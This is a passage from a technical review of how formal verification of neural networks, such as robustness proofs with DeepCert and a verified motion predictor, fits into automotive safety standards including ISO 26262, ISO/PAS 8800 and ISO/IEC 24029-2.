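Salay and Czarnecki say formal verification suffers when people cannot interpret the implementation, because someone has to make sense of the results. That is only partly true of neural networks, since a verifier can prove a property without anyone understanding the weights. Understanding matters more when the property fails, because engineers then have to judge whether a counterexample is dangerous and how to remove it. In ordinary code they can look for the faulty line, but a network has no such line, and retraining it may break properties that held before.

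### What is a pedestrian?

The missing specification is a more serious obstacle to proof than the unreadable weights. The training set cannot replace a specification because it is incomplete, it may contain too few of the rare situations that matter most for safety, and the mix of situations on the road may change after training. Training does not count as verification either, because it fits the network to the examples, and agreement with them is weak evidence of correct behavior on other inputs.

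The lack of a written definition of a pedestrian is less of a problem for testing than for formal verification. A tester can show a picture to a colleague and ask whether it contains a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki similarly argue that, because everyone is an expert on recognising pedestrians, a reviewer who could follow a detector's logic would notice mistakes even without a specification. Formal verification can use this knowledge only after someone has expressed it mathematically.

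According to Salay and colleagues, developers can specify part of the task. They can state the top-level requirement, "identify pedestrians", and trace it to the hazards. They can also specify in detail what the training data should contain and check the data against that specification. Between these two levels, a neural network lacks the design that, in ordinary software, would determine the output for every input.

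They propose requiring a partial specification where possible, instead of a complete one. They suggest using the rule that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall to filter out false detections, guide training, or check the network after training. They cite Reluplex for the check after training, so they saw early on that formal verification could supply evidence about a partial specification.

The height rule is simple enough to write as a property. Suppose a detector draws a box around each pedestrian and estimates the distance. With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, a person's height in metres is roughly the height of the box in pixels times the distance in metres, divided by 1,000. Nine feet is 2.74 metres, so the property is:

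box height × distance < 2,740

At 20 metres, for example, the box must be less than 137 pixels high.

A verifier would have to cover every image the camera can produce to prove this for the detector. A single line of code after the detector would guarantee the same thing by rejecting any box that breaks the rule. SMIRK's hand-written plausibility rules already work this way. For any property that concerns only the output, checking each output as it occurs is easier than proving the property for the network.

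The rule also helps with only one of SMIRK's two hazards. It can remove a false detection that would cause ghost braking, but it cannot reveal a pedestrian the detector missed. A useful property for missed pedestrians must connect the input with the output, for example by requiring a detection whenever an upright adult stands within 50 metres. The verifier would then need a mathematical description of all images that show such an adult, which nobody can write. Robustness proofs avoid this problem by starting from a single image that a person has already labelled.

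Proofs are much more useful where a full specification exists, as with the lookup table that the ACAS Xu networks approximate. Salay and colleagues would allow the standard to require conventional programming in such cases. Applied strictly, this would exclude the networks that are easiest to verify and leave machine learning only where specifications are incomplete. A blanket requirement seems too strict, since the ACAS Xu developers had a legitimate engineering reason to use networks: the table was too large.

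Salay and colleagues doubt that more or better training data can make the error rate low enough for perception at high integrity levels. They would also require fault tolerance, such as a safety envelope that limits what the network may do, or several detectors trained on different data, so that disagreement between them reveals a possible mistake.

### What counts as a software unit?

Proofs about programs such as Scania's steering module work unit by unit, so doing the same for a neural network requires deciding what its units are. ISO 26262 expects a hierarchy of components, each with limited size and a clear purpose. This structure makes a system easier to understand and lets engineers combine proofs about its parts.

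A network trained end to end, which turns raw camera data into steering commands, has no such hierarchy, and its layers are not components in the standard's sense. Salay and colleagues argue that even if researchers found a group of neurons that detects lane markings, retraining on slightly different data could change that structure arbitrarily. They therefore recommend that the standard not encourage end-to-end learning, and that developers use networks only for single components within a programmed architecture. They also say that a single network can be too complex for one component, and that this is hard to judge when people can't interpret its internal workings.

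ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, addresses the question in two annexes. In the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), Annex C is a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning, including a part on tailoring Part 6, and Annex F covers identifying software units within systems based on neural networks. Both annexes are informative, so they offer guidance but set no requirements. The published specification covers machine learning in general and, according to ISO, does not focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks.

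The choice of unit affects what a proof can contribute. If the whole network is the unit, the proof has to run from input to final output. Like Scania's steering module after inlining, the network then has no intermediate contracts to break up the problem, which helps explain why verifiers struggle as networks grow.

Treating each layer as a unit makes every proof smaller, but the layers have no requirements of their own. A verifier calculates bounds on the values in every layer only as part of one proof about one set of inputs. These bounds do not describe what the layer is for, and they change when the network is retrained.

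A third possibility is to treat the program that runs the network as the unit and the weights as its configuration data. Ordinary formal verification could then show that the program never divides by zero or reads outside its memory, whatever the weights are. This proof would be sound at ASIL D and fit the standard's tables, but it would not show whether the car recognises pedestrians. Anyone who cites formal verification of a network in an assurance argument therefore needs to state which of these units the proof covers.

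### The third edition of ISO 26262

The next edition may settle some of these questions. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (January 2024) reported a plan to tailor the application of Part 6 to machine learning. It also described an expected extension of Annex C, which currently covers configurable software, to the configuration of machine learning. If the final text follows that plan, the standard itself would give some support for treating weights as configuration data. Guidance on machine learning would also move from the annexes of a separate specification into the main standard for automotive software.

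The German standards body DIN lists the new Part 6 as a working draft begun on 21 October 2024 (*Road vehicles*). The consultancy Omnex reports in its *Automotive Standards Update* (July 2026) that Part 6 drew about 300 comments, more than any other part. Omnex also lists machine learning validation, including training data and drift in neural networks, among the gaps that the committees still need to address.

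Some parts have since moved further. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on the draft international standard for Part 8, which covers supporting processes, according to the record for ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026). A draft international standard is the version that national standards bodies vote on. Part 10, the guidelines, went to ballot the same day. In Britain, BSI is collecting comments on the draft of Part 12, which covers motorcycles, until 7 December.

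Ward (2024), in *Evolution of Functional Safety*, gave the fourth quarter of 2027 as the likely publication date of the new edition, while Omnex expects the second quarter of 2028. Omnex's date may be too late, because Omnex also placed the draft ballot at the end of 2027, and the ballot for Parts 8 and 10 opened about a year earlier. Until the new edition appears, a developer who wants a proof about a network to count as evidence has to argue for it under the 2018 edition.

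## Where do ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC 24029-2 place formal evidence?

Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers are expected to build an assurance argument for their own project. They can include proofs about neural networks as evidence, but the document gives proofs no specific role. ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains how to apply formal methods to neural networks in any industry, but it does not specify how much proof is needed for a given level of risk.

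### Where a proof could enter ISO/PAS 8800

According to the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, AI has so many uses and changes so quickly that nobody can set detailed requirements for the process or the product. The specification therefore concentrates on principles for a project's own assurance argument. As Werling and colleagues noted, its methods carry no ASIL ratings, so it has no equivalent of the method tables in ISO 26262.

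The main clauses follow an AI system through its life, and a proof could contribute at several points:

| Clause | Subject | Possible use of a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Assurance arguments | Evidence for a claim about the network |
| 9 | Safety requirements | A reason to state part of a requirement mathematically |
| 10 | Choice of technology and architecture | Grounds for choosing a network small enough to verify |
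| 12 | Verification and validation | A result for every input in a set, alongside tests |
| 13 | Safety analysis | Counterexamples whose causes engineers can investigate |
| 14 | Operation | A new proof after retraining |

No clause or annex title in ISO/PAS 8800 mentions formal methods. Clause 12 has headings for testing a component, methods of testing it, and virtual and physical tests, but none for proof. The introduction refers readers to Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029, a general overview of robustness assessment, but not to Part 2, which covers formal methods and had been published more than a year earlier.

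*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example written for the British standards body BSI, lists the main requirements of Clause 12. Developers must gather evidence that the AI system meets its safety requirements and has no unintended functions or properties. A proof could help with both. But developers must also test each component that can be tested on its own, and then the integrated system. They must derive the test cases with established methods, including those that ISO 26262 lists for software units, such as boundary value analysis.

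A proof can therefore supplement these tests but cannot replace all of them. NVIDIA's argument for dropping unit tests of proved code would be harder to make here than under ISO 26262.

Verifiers are better suited to another requirement, that developers must report to the team responsible for the larger system if a network meets its safety requirements in only part of the input space. A verifier can sometimes prove a property for one region and find a counterexample in another, which helps show that team where the property holds and where it fails.

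Hawkins describes the input space in two ways. The semantic input space is the world the vehicle drives in, as described by the operational design domain (ODD). The syntactic input space is the format of the data, such as the size and resolution of the images. Safety requirements concern the semantic space, but verifiers work only on the syntactic one, so for a proof to support a safety requirement, someone has to translate a condition such as "a stop sign in fog" into a set of pixel values.

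### Evidence, targets and assurance arguments

Clause 8 covers the categories of evidence, the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and how to evaluate the finished argument. A certificate fits more easily into a qualitative argument. If the requirement is detection in 95% of video frames, a proof that one image keeps its label under every level of haze up to some limit does not give a percentage. It can support the claim that light haze alone does not make the network lose a sign it has already recognised.

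Annex B contains an example of a complete assurance argument. In the August 2024 draft, ISO included a pattern for supervised machine learning, meaning training on labelled examples, and a part on "assurance claim points". These mark the places in an argument where a developer must justify confidence in a particular step. The draft had examples for an assumption, an inference and a piece of evidence. For a robustness proof, the corresponding questions would be:

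- **Assumption:** do the inputs in the proof resemble those the car will meet?
- **Inference:** does robustness on those inputs support the claim about safety?
- **Evidence:** is the verifier sound, and did it analyse the right network?

Most research on verifiers addresses only the last of these.

Annex D discusses the safety-related properties of AI systems, which ISO takes from a broader list in ISO/IEC 22989, a standard on AI terminology. Developers can use these properties to construct a claim that the remaining risk is reasonable. Proofs are most advanced for robustness, so a certificate could support that part of the claim.

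The lack of ASIL ratings is an advantage for perception networks, because many of them have no ASIL. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm analyse a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. A perception component checks whether the car is on such a road. If it wrongly approves the road, the driver may let go when the car still needs steering. The functional safety analysis rates this hazard QM because the driver remains responsible. But an ISO 21448 analysis gives severity S2 and controllability C2, which is enough to require further risk assessment.

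ISO 26262 would never recommend formal verification for that component. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a developer could use it whatever the rating, but no table would recommend it. The ratings still matter for the program that runs the network because, as Hawkins notes, ISO 26262 continues to apply to hardware faults and conventional software faults.

### What ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers

ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers how developers who have to assess a network's robustness can select, apply and manage formal methods. They first describe the system in a mathematical model, then state the requirement mathematically, and finally use a formal method to get a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

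The first task is to define the domain, the set of possible inputs. Developers must describe it by clearly defined attributes. For face recognition, these might include a minimum size of 40 by 40 pixels and a limit on how much of the face something may hide. The standard then defines four properties:

| Property | Meaning | Example for a sign-recognition network |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | How far the output stays the same when inputs change | Light haze does not change the label "stop sign" |
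| Sensitivity | How far the output varies when inputs change | Replacing the stop sign with a speed limit sign changes the label |
| Relevance | How much one input affects the output compared with the others | Pixels on the sign matter more than pixels in the sky |
| Reachability | Whether an AI agent can get into a given set of states in its environment | The car never enters the junction without stopping |

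Stability includes local robustness. Developers can ask whether the output varies by less than a threshold over a given domain, or how large the domain can become before the output stops being stable. To prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs, a developer must state a stability property.

Sensitivity means responding to informative changes in the input. It matters because a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable. A note in the published text reverses the definition, describing a more sensitive network as less likely to change its output when the change in the input is informative. The 2022 draft stated it correctly.

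ISO/IEC 24029-2 distinguishes local properties, which concern one sample, from global properties, which hold for all possible inputs. For example, one local property is that a picture of a car keeps its label when rotated by up to five degrees. According to the standard, this guarantee does not extend to any other picture, and global properties are harder to write when the inputs are pixels.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 includes the methods that verifiers already use, solvers and abstract interpretation. It also includes reachability analysis, for environments with and without randomness, and model checking, which explores the possible states of a system. It covers networks with piecewise linear functions such as ReLU, as well as binarized networks, recurrent networks and transformers.

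Under ISO/IEC 24029-2, developers can apply formal methods throughout a network's life. During design, they can check which features the network recognises and how well it separates the classes. During verification, they can cover parts of the input domain and measure the effect of perturbations. The standard also has clauses on deployment and on changes in robustness during operation.

ISO/IEC presents formal methods as a complement to other assessments. It says they apply to all types of neural network but warns that they can have trouble with large ones.

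A car maker could use ISO/IEC 24029-2 to produce a robustness proof and cite that proof in the assurance argument that ISO/PAS 8800 requires. Hawkins's worked example comes close to doing this.

### From missed stop signs to a number for the network

The example concerns a camera-based network that detects road signs for an automated vehicle. The analysis starts with an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. The car sees each sign in many video frames, so it has many chances to detect it. Engineers consider how many detections the car needs, how fast it may be going and how well it brakes in bad conditions. They then set three requirements:

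- Detect stop signs on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, avoid reporting one with a probability above 99% per frame.
- Place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These requirements limit missed signs less than they seem to. A car at 50 km/h covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, or about 58 frames at ten frames per second. If errors were independent between frames, missing a sign in 5% of them would hardly matter. But the network might miss a sign with graffiti on it in every frame. A network that detected 19 out of 20 signs in every frame, and never detected the other one, would also reach about 95%.

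The limit on false detections depends just as much on the rest of the system. At ten frames per second, a 1% error rate would produce a false stop sign every ten seconds on average. The software that tracks objects over time would have to filter out nearly all of these false detections.

Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one for the network: its mean average precision (mAP) on stop signs must be at least 0.90. This standard measure for object detectors depends on three things:

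- Recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds.
- Precision is the share of its detections that are correct.
- Intersection over union measures how well a predicted box matches the true one. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, where a detection counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough. Mean average precision averages this over classes, so for stop signs alone the two are equal.

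An average precision of 0.90 does not guarantee that a detector meets the original requirements. A detector that finds 90 of 100 signs and never reports a false one has an average precision of 0.90, so it passes, but its recall is 90%, not 95%. It might also draw a box 10% too small in each direction around a sign 80 metres away. The intersection over union would be 0.81, which many tests would accept, but if the car estimates distance from the size of the box, it will place the sign about nine metres too far away.

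Hawkins recognises that developers must justify the threshold and calculate the distances from the video, but he does not work through that step. A proof about the network would have the same weakness.

The last requirement, robustness, is that the network reach 0.90 across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, sign damage and obstruction, which together make 1,728 combinations. The data set has about 52,000 images in 43 classes, an average of roughly 1,200 per class, so each class has fewer than one image per combination. Some combinations are impossible in practice, and developers can fill gaps with artificial images, as Hawkins does, but testing every combination thoroughly would take far more data. This is one reason to want a method that covers a whole range of conditions at once.

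### What DeepCert proves and what it tests

To check robustness to fog, Hawkins uses DeepCert, a method for image classifiers that Paterson, Wu and colleagues published in 2021. He reports that the selected network keeps an mAP of at least 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. He says DeepCert gives both test and formal verification evidence, but does not say which kind this result is.

DeepCert models haze by blending an image with a uniform colour. If x₀ is the original image, c is the colour of the haze and ε is its level, the hazy image is:

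x(ε) = (1 − ε)x₀ + εc

The image is clear at ε = 0, and only the haze remains at ε = 1. At ε = 0.5, white haze turns a black pixel mid-grey.

This is a much larger change than ordinary robustness proofs allow. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a verifier checks every image within 0.5 per pixel of x₀, that set always contains a plain grey image. No network could keep the label "stop sign" for all images within that distance of one picture and "speed limit" for all images within that distance of another, because both sets contain the same grey image. DeepCert avoids this by checking only the images that the haze formula produces, which form a straight line from the clear picture to the plain colour.

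A tester can move along that line in steps, running the network at a haze level of 0.1, then 0.2, and so on. This is quick and works for any network, but it can miss a label change that occurs only between 0.32 and 0.34. For a formal proof, the user gives a verifier the formula and the network. DeepCert uses the verifier Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. Every pixel depends linearly on the single variable ε, so the formula fits directly into the solver's constraints. If the solver finds no haze level up to 0.5 that changes the label, it has proved the property for that image over that whole range.

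The mAP figure is best read as a test result, because mAP is a statistic over a set of pictures. The network in the example is also an object detector, whereas DeepCert was designed for classifiers, which only name what an image shows. The data appear to match a public German benchmark of cropped sign pictures that DeepCert's developers used in their experiments. It has the same number of classes and about the same number of images. On such pictures, a network has to name a sign but not find it.

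Even with proofs for individual images, the overall result would be partly statistical. Suppose a verifier proved for 930 of 1,000 images that haze up to 0.5 never changes the correct label. The result would be certain for each of those 930 images, but 93% would only be an estimate of how often it holds for images outside the set.

Each proof would also be about artificial haze. Real photographs contain sensor noise, and fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a real foggy picture will almost never lie on the line that DeepCert checks. The proof is some evidence that the network handles such pictures correctly, but it does not guarantee this.

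In the standard optical model of fog, the share of light that reaches the camera falls exponentially with distance, and visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. Under this model, a haze level of 0.5 for a sign 80 metres away would correspond to a visibility of about 350 metres. If visibility drops to 100 metres, the haze level at 80 metres is about 0.91, and only signs within about 23 metres stay below 0.5.

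The result therefore covers fairly light fog at the distance the requirement specifies, but the robustness requirement also includes high fog. To allow for this, Hawkins suggests that engineers might restrict the system to a certain level of fog. He also wants to show that the network spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but a haze curve for the network alone cannot show that.

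### Aviation as a comparison

Aviation has been more explicit about what a proof may replace. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for airborne software, explains how formal analysis of ordinary code can replace some tests. In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), which examines how proofs could support the agency's objectives for machine learning. The report's example network estimates a mechanical bearing's remaining useful life from measurements of its condition. Engineers can state some of the network's required behaviour directly, for example that the estimate should not rise as signs of damage grow. In this respect the network is more like ACAS Xu than a stop-sign detector, so ForMuLA does not solve the problem of specifying what a camera should see. But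 in ForMuLA a regulator and a manufacturer work out together which objectives a proof can support, a question that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves to each developer.

### Related standards and the next version

Several documents in preparation could give formal evidence a clearer role. The most relevant is ISO/IEC TS 42119-3, on the verification and validation of AI systems. Its final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), presents formal methods, simulation and evaluation as complements to testing. The draft suggests starting with conventional tests and then adding formal methods, which range from run-time monitoring to theorem proving and generally give more assurance the more effort they take.

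Two passages in that draft could mislead developers. The draft first describes soundness as identifying all valid behaviours, which is closer to completeness, and then gives the usual definition. It also recommends strengthening the input or output condition if a solver cannot decide a property. With a stronger input condition, the solver may finish, but the proof covers fewer inputs, and the developer has to report that smaller set of inputs in the assurance argument.

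ISO/IEC sent the draft back to the committee in October 2025. A second version reached the final approval stage on 6 February 2026, according to the record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI*. A draft of Part 3 of the robustness series, BSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2026), covers statistical methods, which a developer would need for results such as the 93% in the haze example.

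The main reference for functional safety in general is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It sorts AI technology into classes, partly by how well existing standards can demonstrate its safety. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the report's general framework to vehicles but does not use the classes explicitly. It notes that ISO 26262 is sufficient for some AI technology, which corresponds to Class I. A small network that approximates a complete lookup table might be a candidate for Class I if a verifier can check it against the table, but a pedestrian detector would not.

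ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to the report, will set requirements instead of only giving guidance. According to the abstract in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 covers processes, methods, techniques and architectures for AI in safety functions, and developers are to use it together with the functional safety standard for their industry. The abstract does not mention formal methods. A comment period on Part 3, which contains examples of application, ended on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

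ISO is also turning ISO/PAS 8800 into a full international standard in several parts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* lists Part 2, on general requirements, as a new project registered on 7 October 2026. ISO registered Part 1, on vocabulary and concepts, the same day. The general requirements will apply to any AI technology, and later parts may refine them for particular methods such as machine learning. A part on machine learning would be the natural place to specify when a proof counts as evidence and what it may replace. A separate technical report on applying the current specification to automotive use cases began in June 2026, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

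## How have German research projects and academic safety arguments used formal evidence?

Before ISO/PAS 8800 existed, German car makers, suppliers and research institutes ran a project called KI Absicherung ("safeguarding AI") to work out what an assurance argument for a neural network should contain. It lasted from July 2019 to June 2022 and used pedestrian detection as its example. Volkswagen led the project and the Fraunhofer institute IAIS coordinated the science. According to the news service idw, it had 24 partners and a budget of €41 million. Its evidence came almost entirely from tests, although a small team at fortiss, a Bavarian state research institute, had proved in 2017 that a network for predicting highway motion obeyed a traffic rule.

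### From known weaknesses to evidence

Blank writes in *Assurance Methodology for In-vehicle AI* (2022) that the partners wanted to systematically identify the insufficiencies of AI functions, make them measurable and reduce them. They also wanted the industry to agree on how to do this and planned to take their results to the ISO/PAS 8800 committee, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*.

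They started from a list of "safety concerns", underlying problems of neural networks that may make a system less safe. Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, gives twelve:

| Group | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Network | Unreliable confidence values; brittleness; incomprehensible behaviour; implausible outputs |
| Data | Wrong or missing labels; poor separation of training and test data; unrepresentative data; an inadequate description of the ODD; changes over time; unknown behaviour in rare critical situations |
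| Metrics | No measure that reflects safety |
| Other | Too much memory, power or computing time |

Half of these concerns are about data. A proof about a finished network can do little for them, because it cannot show whether the training images were labelled correctly. Robustness proofs most directly address brittleness, meaning that small changes in the input disrupt the output. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) refines the list and credits the idea of safety concerns with inspiring ISO/PAS 8800.

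In Schwalbe's scheme, as in ISO 21448, a triggering event such as snow makes a weakness dangerous. The event turns a safety concern into a wrong output, which leads to an unsafe control action and then a hazard. *Schlussbericht KI-Absicherung* (Nagel, 2022), the final report of the supplier Valeo, describes how Valeo worked backwards along this chain. Engineers listed the unsafe control actions, described the scenarios that could cause them, and derived a requirement on the network from each scenario. For example, if low sun makes a brittle detector miss a pedestrian and the car fails to brake, the detector must keep its performance in glare.

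The developers of each method worked with a safety engineer, known in the project as a "safety buddy", to collect the evidence. For brittleness, they added simulated bright sunlight, random noise or local motion blur to test images and compared the network's performance on the altered and original images. They tested both an ordinary network and one trained with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of the training images to make a network more robust.

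Valeo also converted test results into degrees of belief that a safety goal was met. It used Dempster-Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability that separates disbelief from lack of knowledge. All the inputs to this calculation were statistics about sets of images.

Probably almost none of the project's evidence was formal. Nagel sorts the project's 147 planned results into seven groups, including requirements (40), methods and measures (18) and synthetic data (12), and none of the groups is for proofs.

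One part of the work did use a mathematical argument, for a monitor that warns when pixels outside a pedestrian's bounding box have influenced the network's decision. Engineers had to show that the monitor's measure detects this influence reliably. They grouped similar cases into equivalence classes and used mathematical induction, which extends a result from one case to the next, so they needed far fewer tests.

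The partners left this argument out of the overall safety argument because the example was very simplified, concerned the monitor instead of the detector, and followed a strategy they had since abandoned. They also left out an argument about a method for explaining the network's decisions because no experiment supported it.

### Why the project's researchers preferred tests

Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) surveyed practical methods for AI safety in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*. Many of them worked for Volkswagen, Bosch, Continental, Valeo and other companies in the field. One of the survey's nine chapters on methods covers verification, and most of that chapter is about testing.

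Besides the difficulty of defining a pedestrian, Houben and colleagues describe a problem with verifying a network over every possible combination of pixels. A safety property is expected to hold only for the tiny, unknown part of those combinations that looks like real images. A verifier that searches all of them may return a counterexample that no camera would record, and engineers would then spend time on a failure that cannot happen. Houben and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to test, or to verify locally, around valid images. They add that even partial requirements, such as a list of the disturbances worth checking, are hard to write.

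Some methods combine a formal rule with a statistical check. Schwalbe's example is the rule that any pixel belonging to a head must also belong to a person. The network has no output for heads, so engineers first look for the concept "head" in its internal values. They check on new images whether the network's results follow the rule. Violations reveal mistakes without labels, but the result covers only the tested images and depends on finding the right internal values.

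An earlier proposal, *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020), called for metrics that would provide statistical evidence or guarantees for an assurance case. KI Absicherung mostly produced statistical evidence rather than guarantees.

### A verified motion predictor

Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, chose a network whose inputs have a physical meaning. Its 84 inputs describe the car's own speed, the nearest vehicles in each direction and the road. Its output is a probability distribution, made up of several bell curves, over possible actions, each a sideways velocity and an acceleration.

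The rule is that if there is a vehicle to the left, the network must never suggest a large velocity to the left. Cheng and colleagues first checked that the training data contained no such manoeuvre. They then translated the network into a mixed-integer program and asked the solver for the highest leftward velocity the network could suggest with a vehicle there. They repeated this for networks with four layers of different widths, on a machine with 12 processor cores:

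| Neurons per layer | Highest leftward velocity | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 m/s | 5 seconds |
| 20 | 0.47 m/s | 9 minutes |
| 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 seconds |
| 40 | 1.96 m/s | 11 minutes |
| 50 | 1.73 m/s | 3.7 hours |
| 60 | Not found | Timed out |

The solver could not find the maximum velocity for the largest network, which had 240 neurons, but it proved in about three hours that the velocity never exceeds 3 m/s. Proving a limit is easier than finding the maximum because the solver can stop once it has ruled out everything above the limit.

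Cheng and colleagues trained several networks on the same data and were surprised that not all of them could guarantee the safety property. The reported worst cases differ by a factor of more than four. Removing dangerous examples from the data was therefore not enough to make all the networks safe. A proof for one network is also weak evidence about another, even when both are trained on the same data.

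The practical value of the proof depends on the limit. A car moving sideways at 0.47 m/s needs more than seven seconds to cross a 3.5-metre lane. At 2.11 m/s it needs less than two seconds, and at 3 m/s just over one. A driver in the next lane could hardly react in that time, so the result for the largest network is correct but gives little reassurance. Cheng and colleagues do not derive a limit from a hazard.

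The rule limits the mean of the distribution, which can hide a dangerous option. If the network gives equal weight to moving left and moving right at 2 m/s, the mean is zero. The software that chooses the action would have to handle this case. The proof also assumes that the 84 inputs are correct. If the perception system misses the vehicle on the left, the rule does not apply, and the network may suggest moving left.

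### Mapping the proof to certification

Cheng and colleagues also propose how to adapt certification to networks. They divide its purpose into three parts and change the evidence for each:

- **Understanding the implementation.** Engineers normally trace each requirement to lines of code. For a network, they would trace individual neurons to the features that activate them.
- **Correctness.** Engineers normally test until they reach a coverage target. For a network, they would drop that target and prove safety properties.
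- **Validity of the specification.** Engineers normally use reviews, prototypes and acceptance tests. For a network, they would also check the training data, because the data are part of the specification.

The coverage target they drop is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. ISO 26262 highly recommends it at ASIL D. For a network with smooth activation functions, a single test achieves it because the code contains no decisions. With ReLUs, every neuron is a decision, and the 240 neurons of the largest predictor have about 10⁷² combinations of active and inactive states.

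Formal verification therefore provides evidence that testing does not, but only for correctness. The other two parts need separate evidence, and Cheng and colleagues achieved the first only partially. They also describe the correctness claims as "best effort" because the written specification is incomplete.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) covers straight-line highway driving. It uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems in which a computer controls physical motion. The researchers first proved which control decisions are safe for any choice of the model's parameters, then checked two trained networks against those conditions. This gave a complete description of the networks' unsafe behaviours, which engineers could use to decide where another component must take over.

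### Where argument patterns place a proof

Argument patterns are templates that developers fill in for their own systems. Most authors draw them in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram notation that breaks a claim into smaller claims until evidence supports each one.

Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017) base their safety case for machine learning on contracts that pair assumptions with guarantees, as Scania does. Their overall claim is that the remaining risk from functional insufficiencies is acceptable. For the motion predictor, the guarantee would be the limit on leftward velocity, which is exactly what the proof would support. One assumption would be that the perception system reports every vehicle in the next lane. A guarantee for the perception system could support this assumption, but that guarantee would be statistical.

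Schwalbe and colleagues, in a 2020 paper on structuring the safety argument for perception networks, sort the evidence by what engineers do:

1. They control how they create the network, through rules for its design, data and training.
2. They verify it by testing, by formal or semi-formal methods, or by inspecting a simpler model that imitates it.
3. They validate it by conventional means such as endurance drives.
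4. They add mechanisms to the system that detect or prevent errors in operation.

A proof belongs to the second group and supports the claim that the network meets its stated requirements. Its main weakness is that it does not show whether those requirements are sufficient for safety. The pattern leaves that question to validation through road testing.

Verification is the fifth stage of AMLAS, which Borg and colleagues followed for SMIRK. A proof at this stage would support the claim that the trained model satisfies its machine learning safety requirements. Developers have to justify these requirements in an earlier stage and show in the last stage that the model still meets them once it is part of the system. Borg and colleagues had to show that their test images were independent of development. With a proof, a developer would instead have to show that the mathematical property expresses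 the requirement and that the verified model is the one in the car. The haze result has a similar role in the BSI use case.

All three patterns allow a proof as an alternative to a test, but they give no rule for choosing between the two.

### Arguments from 2025 and 2026

*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure for whole-vehicle safety arguments, based on a German project on automated trucks. It separates arguments about the product from arguments about the development process, legal compliance, conformity with standards and the context. A separate soundness argument covers how the developers dealt with uncertainty in the safety argument itself. "Sound" here means that experts judge the remaining uncertainty to be small enough, which is different from the soundness of a verifier.

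In this structure, a proof about a network would support the product argument. Doubts about its assumptions or about the verification tool would belong in the soundness argument, where assessors could examine them separately. Loba and colleagues do not discuss proofs about networks.

Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, apply the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 to five weaknesses of perception networks. They combine it with the corresponding analysis for cybersecurity, since an attacker can exploit the same weaknesses. Their remedies are mainly better data, monitoring, plausibility checks and robust training, and do not include formal proofs.

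To address lack of robustness, Pavlitska and colleagues set the safety goal of ensuring that perception models withstand manipulated inputs. Because they wrote this goal for the network, a certificate could support it more directly than it could support a vehicle-level goal such as "brake if, and only if, a collision is imminent".

*A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates that quantifying confidence in an argument with about 350 elements takes 13 to 26 hours, depending on the method. Dempster-Shafer theory, which Valeo used, takes the longest. The estimates assume an average of five minutes to score each piece of evidence, which seems short for a proof if a reviewer has to check the property and the input set.

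These methods treat formal and statistical evidence alike, and they can be used to compare the two. In the simplest Bayesian case, if a claim needs two independent supports, its probability is the product of theirs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer is 99.9% sure that a proof is correct but only 60% sure that the proved property is the one that matters for safety. Confidence in the claim is then about 60%, and a better verifier cannot raise it above that. If the engineer is 90% sure of a test result and 90% sure that the test images resemble the road, confidence is 81%. A less certain test can therefore support a safety claim better than a nearly certain proof of a less relevant property.

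### Proofs, or more data and tests?

Cheng and colleagues argue for formal proof because testing neural networks has limits. Their results revealed differences between networks that checking the training data had not prevented. Khlaaf and Ryan doubt the value of local robustness proofs, but they call Reluplex promising for cases where machine learning is used to reimplement a well-specified conventional system.

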